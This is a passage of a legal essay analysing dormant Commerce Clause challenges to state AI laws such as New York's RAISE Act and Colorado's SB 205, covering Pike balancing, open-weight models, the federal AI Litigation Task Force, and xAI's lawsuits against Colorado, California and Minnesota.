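J.B. Branch argued in *Executive Preemption and the Dormant Commerce Clause After Pataki and Paxton* (*Harvard Law Review* blog, 2026) that AI companies already adapt their products to different privacy and consumer protection laws. In his view, *Pataki*'s factual premise no longer holds, and there is little evidence that existing state AI laws impose a clearly excessive burden.

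This is a good answer for a hosted chatbot, which runs on the company's own servers. The company can identify most users in New York and either turn on the features New York requires for them or refuse to serve them. Courts generally uphold laws that protect a site's users if they apply only to users in the state, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The Dormant Commerce Clause and Internet User Protections*. The law firm Arnold & Porter similarly advised the American Innovators Network, a technology industry group, that a *Pike* claim is relatively unlikely to succeed when a company can separate its markets by location (*Restrictions under the Dormant Commerce Clause on State Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, 2025).

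Branch's answer works less well for a duty that applies during training. Suppose New York required developers to remove certain material from their training data. A chatbot company could still block New Yorkers, but it would have to train two models to give them a compliant one and keep the original for everyone else.

Kevin Frazier, a fellow at the University of Texas School of Law, considers this the main difference between AI and pork. "A pig is a pig," he told a House subcommittee in *Submitted Statement of Kevin Frazier* (2025), but a model trained under one state's rules will differ from a model trained under another's. Developers cannot afford 50 training runs that may each take months, so one state's rules would change the model everyone gets. He and Adam Thierer made much the same argument in an article posted by Thierer's employer, the R Street Institute, writing that pork producers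 could raise some pigs for California and others for the rest of the country.

As Notice & Comment's *Eliminating State Law "Obstruction" of National Artificial Intelligence Policy* points out, Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote in *Ross* that it was "practically all but impossible" for pork producers to separate pigs by destination, but California still won. A chatbot company that cannot afford a second model can stop serving New York, just as a pork producer can stop selling in California.

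Frazier still has a point about the effect on people in other states. Pork from pigs given more room is much the same product in Ohio, but a model trained differently may give Ohioans different answers. That would be a stronger argument that a state law burdens interstate commerce than the cost of new barns.

However, most of the duties in New York's RAISE Act do not control training. A company can publish a safety protocol and report incidents without changing the model. Colorado's law comes closer to controlling training, since a developer that finds a risk of discrimination may have to retrain its system. Frazier predicted in The Regulatory Review's *Extraterritorial Limits on States as Laboratories of AI Policy* that the two states' laws would likely force leading labs to change how they train models. Frazier and Thierer acknowledged that some AI laws may leave the product unchanged in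 other states, though they thought it hard to tell which ones.

Frazier also defends territorial limits on democratic grounds, arguing that New York's legislature should not decide what technology Montanans can use because they cannot vote in New York. As evidence of overreach, he quotes the RAISE Act's sponsor, who wanted to "keep everyone in the city, state, country, and world safe." But under *Healy*, a law's practical effect counts for more than its sponsor's aims. The democratic argument also applies to Proposition 12, which Iowa farmers could not vote on.

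Frazier conceded that courts and scholars disagree about where in the Constitution these territorial limits come from. In *The Obstruction Doctrine* (Cato Institute, 2026), he proposed a separate doctrine against state laws that undermine the conditions for a functioning union, partly because *Ross* had narrowed the dormant Commerce Clause. The International Center for Law & Economics (2025), which also worries about states imposing their preferences on the national economy, described *Ross* as part of a "significant retreat" by the courts.

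### An open-weight model from Seattle

Perault and Ramaswamy's argument is strongest for open-weight models. Suppose a Seattle company with no New York customers posts a frontier model's weights online, and a New York company downloads the model and uses it in a product. The RAISE Act covers models "developed, deployed, or operating" in New York, so Perault and Ramaswamy would say that the Seattle company has to comply because of the New York company's decision. If the Seattle company had more than $500 million in revenue, the act's heaviest duties would apply. It has no technical way to keep the model out of New York, and people could easily ignore a license that prohibited its use there.

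Under the extraterritoriality principle, New York would point out that the model runs in the state and could harm people there, so the commerce is not wholly outside its borders. But the law places a duty on the developer in Seattle as well as on the company using the model in New York. Mezzina explained in a16z's discussion why this could matter. California can ban the sale of pork from confined pigs, but he thought it would raise serious constitutional questions if California made it illegal to confine pigs in Iowa whose meat later reached California. The Seattle developer is in a similar position to the Iowa farmer.

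It also resembles the drug manufacturers in *Ellison*, whom Minnesota could penalize for sales in other states if the drug later reached a Minnesota patient. Arnold & Porter noted the resemblance when it considered a similar hypothetical, but thought the claim uncertain because *Ellison* was about prices. The firm uses "middle-category" for cases about laws that regulate out-of-state conduct with some in-state effects, and says it is too soon to know how courts will decide them. The size of the local effect may matter. New York would have a stronger case if a hospital there used the model to help treat thousands of patients than if one hobbyist were testing it.

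William Jay, the third lawyer in a16z's discussion, raised a related concern about laws that prohibit a company from marketing a model until it has filed disclosures with the state. If the ban applies in every state, the company needs one state's permission to do business in the others. Jay admitted that the paperwork might not be a large burden, so his argument is stronger under extraterritoriality than under *Pike*.

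Under *Pike* balancing, the Seattle developer can show that it cannot leave New York or offer a separate version there, and it may have no price to raise. Arnold & Porter lists all three among the best grounds for a challenge after *Ross*, along with a heavier burden on consumers in other states than on those in the regulating state. The developer would struggle to show the last of these, because New Yorkers would lose as much as anyone if it withdrew the model.

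Even if a developer cannot avoid the RAISE Act, the burden can still be small. The developer would mainly have to publish its safety protocol and report incidents. If an unaffiliated company had modified the model, the developer could explain in its report how little it knew about the incident, according to the signing statement quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). A company with $500 million in revenue would struggle to convince a court that these duties are clearly excessive.

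A law that prohibited the release or required retraining would be much more vulnerable. New York might respond that posting weights is a business choice, which the Commerce Clause does not protect under *Exxon*. Perault and Ramaswamy reply that the current and previous presidential administrations both supported open-source models, but an administration's policy preference does not displace state law. Their stronger point is that users in every state could lose access to the model, which goes beyond harm to one developer's business. The Roberts group in *Ross* took that kind of market-wide effect seriously.

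Under *Pike*, courts also consider whether the state could protect its residents as well with less effect outside its borders. New York could regulate the company that uses a model rather than its developer, as Perault and Ramaswamy prefer. That would probably be enough for a hiring tool that rejects qualified applicants because of their race. It would be less effective against a danger that only the developer has the information and resources to find before release.

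### Whether courts will second-guess the benefits

In *Legal Issues Raised by the Proposed Executive Order on AI Preemption* (2025), Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI challenged the claim that these laws bring little benefit. He was commenting on a draft order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. He called the view that the RAISE Act would not improve safety "transparently, a policy judgment," which he thought courts would leave to New York's legislature. He also noted that the *Pike* Court had distinguished Arizona's fruit-packing rule from safety laws, an area where it had long accepted local regulation. Bullock first called a16z's argument "legally meritless" as applied to the laws named in the draft, but a month later, in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order* (2025), he called it "legally dubious."

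The essay gives Bullock some support. Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that the RAISE Act did not contain "a single provision" strengthening protections against unsafe AI, but they had already quoted its requirement that developers use "appropriate safeguards to prevent unreasonable risk of critical harm." A court could doubt that those safeguards would work but could not say that the bill had none.

Bullock overstates his case when he reads *Ross* to mean that state laws are generally safe unless they purposefully discriminate. Six justices kept *Pike* balancing for neutral laws. Jed Stiglitz, who directs Cornell's Center for Law and AI, similarly said in Axios' *Why Trump's AI executive order could crumble in court* (2025) that the core of the argument requires discrimination, but Perault and Ramaswamy's main argument does not require it.

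Courts have also rejected states' safety claims. Mezzina gave the example of Iowa's ban on 65-foot trucks, which the Supreme Court struck down in 1981. The ban disrupted traffic across the Midwest, and the Court did not believe that these trucks were more dangerous than the 55-foot ones Iowa allowed. AI developers would need similar evidence that safety protocols and incident reports do little to prevent harm. Ramaswamy and Perault (2026) acknowledged in *The Evidence Gap* that judges almost never have the data to weigh costs and benefits well. The lack of data is a bigger problem for developers than for states, because the challenger must show that a law's burden on interstate commerce is clearly excessive.

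## How have Commerce Clause challenges to state AI laws fared in court?

Developers have had little chance to present such evidence, because no judge is known to have ruled on a Commerce Clause challenge to a state AI law. Elon Musk's xAI brought one against Colorado in April 2026, but the case stalled before the court reached the Commerce Clause claim. In December 2025, the federal government had announced its own plan to challenge state AI laws.

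### The federal plan

On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump signed an executive order that gave the attorney general 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force (Federal Register, 2025). The task force's only job is to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy of light national regulation. It can sue on the grounds that a law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful. Trump also gave the Commerce Department 90 days to publish a list of "onerous" state laws and told it to deny some federal broadband money to states with those laws.

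The order cannot preempt a state law because it only directs federal officials and is neither a statute nor a regulation authorized by Congress. Trump therefore told his advisers to draft a preemption bill that would spare otherwise lawful state rules on child safety and a few other subjects. He also told the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting standard that would displace conflicting state ones. Without a new federal rule, the task force has to persuade a court that a state law is already invalid.

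Congress had recently declined to preempt state AI laws. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on them from a budget bill. Notice & Comment, the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog, reports that the Senate's version of the moratorium would have lasted ten years and used broadband money to pressure states, as Trump's order later did.

The vote to remove the proposal from the bill does not change how the dormant Commerce Clause applies. Congress can permit state laws that the doctrine would otherwise forbid, but only by passing a statute. Perault and Ramaswamy are right that Congress's inaction gives states no new authority, but it doesn't weaken the states' position either, because they regulate under their own powers and don't need a grant from Congress. Still, a judge reluctant to strike down a state law could point out that the industry can go back to Congress. Gorsuch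 noted in *Ross* that pork producers had been asking Congress for relief since 2015.

Notice & Comment also ran a three-part series on the litigation plan, based on a leaked draft of the order. The series argued that courts should not let the executive branch bring dormant Commerce Clause suits against state laws that don't discriminate. Private companies usually bring these claims, because the laws cost them money, and the series identified no case in which the executive branch had brought one to the Supreme Court. It also argued that letting the president pick which neutral state laws to attack would give him power over interstate commerce at Congress's expense.

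The main objection is that a judge, not the president, decides whether the state law is valid, and Congress can change the result by statute no matter who sued. Keeping the Justice Department out would also do little for the states as long as companies can raise the same claim. The series is more persuasive about a law that no company has challenged, because the government would then be asking a court for a policy that Congress had declined to enact, without having lost any money itself.

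### xAI's complaint against Colorado

xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, is a Nevada company with headquarters in California. On April 9, 2026, it asked the federal trial court in Colorado to block SB 205, the algorithmic discrimination law, before it took effect on June 30. In its complaint, xAI (2026) made two claims under the First Amendment, two under the Commerce Clause, one for vagueness and one for equal protection.

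The first Commerce Clause count challenged the law's extraterritorial reach. xAI accepted that *Ross* allows state laws with effects elsewhere, but argued that Colorado had gone further by regulating "transactions that are consummated entirely outside of Colorado." The law did not require the residents it protected to be in Colorado at the time. For example, xAI said, if a Coloradan visited the out-of-state office of a healthcare company that had no Colorado offices but had contracted to use Grok, and someone there used Grok to make a medical decision, xAI could be liable and face a penalty of $20,000 per violation.

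This example exposes a weakness in the statute that geolocation would not fix, because geolocation shows where a patient is, not where they live. xAI also cited a useful precedent, *Styczinski v. Arnold* (2022), in which the Eighth Circuit ruled against a Minnesota law on bullion traders that covered sales to Minnesota residents anywhere in the world.

But that decision came before *Ross* and does not bind courts in Colorado. The exception for out-of-state transactions that Gorsuch left open in *Ross* covers people "with no connection to the State," while Colorado's law applied only to developers doing business there. Even if xAI were right, a court could stop Colorado from applying the law to decisions made elsewhere and leave the rest in force. xAI added that none of the major developers has its headquarters in Colorado, but that does not help it much because all the companies affected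 in *Exxon* were from outside Maryland.

xAI used reasoning from *Pataki* in its second Commerce Clause count, which relied on *Pike*. It wrote that AI systems "function similarly to the internet, rail, or highway" and need a cohesive national scheme of regulation. It took this language from *Johnson*, the 1999 case in which the Tenth Circuit followed *Pataki*, and named *Pataki* in neither count. *Johnson* was the better choice because Tenth Circuit decisions bind federal trial judges in Colorado. However, the same court later upheld Kansas's limits on online payday loans, so *Johnson* does not put every online business beyond a state's reach.

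To show a burden, xAI alleged that it would have to change Grok nationwide and perhaps retrain it. It called the cost of retraining significant but gave no estimate in this count. To show that the burden was excessive, it relied mostly on White House statements about the AI race, including Trump's complaint in the executive order about "50 different regulatory regimes." Those statements reflect the administration's policy and aren't evidence of what Colorado's law would cost.

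xAI also might not have to change Grok everywhere. The company alleged that every method of compliance would alter the model's training data, architecture or fine-tuning, but one method it listed was rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a user's message. If a new prompt satisfied the law, xAI could limit it to customers making decisions about Coloradans. A lender or employer usually knows an applicant's address, so it could identify those decisions.

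xAI was inconsistent about the law's benefits. In the *Pike* count, it argued that the law added little because civil rights statutes "already prohibit discriminatory outcomes" in the same fields. In its First Amendment argument, it had described several of the same statutes as targeting intentional discrimination. If that description is right, Colorado's law offered new protection against unintentional discrimination, and a court would have to count this as a local benefit.

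### Intervention, pause and repeal

The Justice Department moved to join the case on April 24, challenging the law under the Equal Protection Clause rather than the Commerce Clause (Justice Department, 2026). It said Colorado was forcing companies to prevent unintentional disparities by race and sex while exempting some discrimination meant to advance diversity.

The equal protection claim also made it easy for the department to join the case. Chief Judge Daniel Domenico let the government in the same day, according to the docket in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *xAI v. Weiser*. He relied on the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which gives the United States an unconditional right to join an equal protection case that the attorney general certifies as important. The government therefore did not have to show that it could bring a dormant Commerce Clause claim, which Notice & Comment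 argued courts should not allow it to do.

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then agreed to a pause in enforcement. On April 27, Magistrate Judge Cyrus Chung ordered Weiser not to begin enforcement or investigations over violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on a preliminary injunction. xAI had not yet asked for that injunction, and Chung gave it until 28 days after Colorado adopts final rules under the law to do so. The order also covers any replacement law from the same legislative session. Chung granted the pause because both sides wanted it and it would save them the cost of litigating, and did not consider whether the law was constitutional.

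The legislature repealed and replaced the law soon afterward. Before xAI sued, a working group convened by Governor Jared Polis had already proposed removing the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination. The replacement, SB 26-189, dropped many of the provisions that xAI had challenged, according to *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, an analysis by the privacy advocacy group EPIC. EPIC thought this might make some or all of xAI's claims moot. If developers no longer have to prevent discrimination, xAI loses most of its argument about retraining Grok. Sequeira (2026), in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*, reported in July that a new federal proposal still singled out the old law.

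SB 26-189 takes effect on January 1, 2027. Mills (2026) reported in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that Weiser had scheduled a hearing on the new rules for October 26. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's copy of the docket, last updated on November 16, 2026, shows no motion for a preliminary injunction, no amended complaint and no ruling on any of the six counts. The latest entry, from October 2, concerns a lawyer's withdrawal. The Commerce Clause counts are therefore undecided, and xAI may have to rewrite them to fit the new law.

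### xAI's suits against California and Minnesota

xAI did not use the Commerce Clause in its other two suits against state AI laws. It filed the first on December 29, 2025, against California's AB 2013. As IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* explains, that law requires developers of generative AI systems available to Californians to publish a summary of their training data. xAI argued that California was compelling its speech, taking its trade secrets without compensation and enforcing a vague law.

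On March 4, 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal denied xAI a preliminary injunction against California's AI training data law. According to The Volokh Conspiracy, he found that the law probably compelled only commercial speech, which states have more freedom to regulate, because the disclosures inform people who may buy access to a model. PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law* reports that he also found the trade secret claim too abstract. AI Law Wiki's *XAI v Bonta* calls this the first federal ruling to uphold a state AI transparency law, but Bernal decided only that xAI had not shown it was likely to win. xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit. The Knight Institute's *xAI v. Bonta* (2026) lists a July 22 brief in the appeal supporting transparency.

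A Commerce Clause claim against AB 2013 would have been harder to make than the one against Colorado's law. The California law covers systems available in the state, and a company can publish a summary of its training data without changing its model for anyone.

In the second suit, filed on July 27, 2026, xAI challenged Minnesota's ban on "nudification" tools, which use AI to add realistic intimate body parts to a picture that did not show them. The penalty is $500,000 per violation. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* lists only a First Amendment claim. xAI left out the Commerce Clause even though the Eighth Circuit, which hears appeals from Minnesota, had ruled against the state's laws on bullion traders and drug prices under that clause. The court refused a temporary restraining order on July 31 and a preliminary injunction on September 4, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three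 months after the law's signing to sue. It also found no irreparable harm, and did not discuss whether xAI was likely to win. xAI appealed the same day.

No known 2026 decision applies the dormant Commerce Clause to a state AI law or cites *Pataki* in a case about one.

### The missing evidence

If a court reaches xAI's *Pike* claim, it will face the lack of data that Ramaswamy and Perault described. In their essay, published five days after xAI sued Colorado, they traced the problem to *Pike*. In that case, the Supreme Court called Arizona's interest "minimal" and its packing rule a "straightjacket," but did not explain how to measure the benefit or the burden, or how far the burden must exceed the benefit. A burden of $2 for every $1 of benefit might not be "clearly excessive," and Ramaswamy and Perault ask whether $3 or $4 would be.

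Their main proposals would create evidence and bring it to court:

- Legislatures would publish estimates of a bill's costs and benefits, along with the alternatives they had rejected, and a government office would check the results every six to twelve months.
- Companies could report their compliance costs anonymously to the Commerce Department.
- The White House office that reviews federal regulations would study state laws that the attorney general or commerce secretary had flagged as too burdensome.
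- The federal government and the attorneys general of other states would submit evidence of a law's costs to the court, and the state that passed it would submit evidence of its benefits.

Better data would help with parts of the *Pike* test. Good cost figures might persuade Sotomayor and Kagan, who found the pork producers' showing of a burden too weak. Data could also show that a cheaper rule would protect residents just as well, which would let a judge compare the costs of the two rules without assigning safety a dollar value. In other cases, data might show that a law achieves almost nothing, as the state's own investigator did in *Pataki*.

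But data would not satisfy Gorsuch, Thomas and Barrett, who objected to the comparison itself. Barrett already accepted that the burden in *Ross* was substantial, so a more precise cost estimate would not have changed her vote. Ramaswamy and Perault acknowledge that some costs and benefits are "apples and oranges," but they point out that federal officials have long done cost-benefit analysis on subjects that are hard to measure. However, an official who puts a dollar value on a life makes a policy choice, and voters can hold the president responsible for it. The three justices doubted that judges should make such choices for a state's voters.

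The data might also be biased. The White House office would study only laws that administration officials already considered too burdensome, and it works for a president who has ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws. Companies would have reason to overstate their costs, and a state could not question an anonymous company in court.

### An alternative to balancing

In a July 2026 Cato Institute publication, Kevin Frazier proposes an "obstruction doctrine" intended to avoid *Pike* balancing. Under it, courts would strike down a state law that closes off a national market, divides a subject that needs one national rule, or hinders federal policy. Frazier says courts have applied these principles for more than a century without naming them, and he finds all three in *Buck v. Kuykendall* (1925).

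Buck lived in Washington State and wanted to run a bus line between Seattle and Portland. Oregon approved, but Washington refused because it thought the route already had enough service. Justice Louis Brandeis wrote for the Supreme Court that the main purpose of Washington's law was "the prohibition of competition," rather than safety or road maintenance. He objected that the state was deciding who could use the highway rather than how they used it. He also thought that only the federal government should judge whether interstate service was adequate, and that Washington was defeating the purpose of federal highway aid.

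*Buck* is a dormant Commerce Clause case, so Frazier has to explain why *Ross* did not weaken it too. He argues that *Ross* cast doubt only on weighing moral preferences against economic costs and did not disturb the principles of market access and national uniformity. This is a fair reading because *Ross* did not overrule the cases on trucks and trains.

More importantly, *Buck* has little in common with most state AI laws. Washington kept a competitor off the road because other companies already served the route. New York does not consider whether the country needs another frontier model before letting a developer release one. Its RAISE Act mainly requires developers to publish and report information, which is closer to the safety rules that Brandeis accepted. Congress had also helped pay for the highway in *Buck*. It has passed no comparable law on AI development, and the Senate's 99–1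 vote makes it hard to argue that states are defeating Congress's purpose.

Frazier's best remaining argument is that AI needs one national rule. To apply it, a court would have to decide when differences between state laws become an obstruction rather than just a burden. It could hardly do that without considering how heavy the burden is and what the states gain from the differences, the weighing Frazier hoped to avoid.
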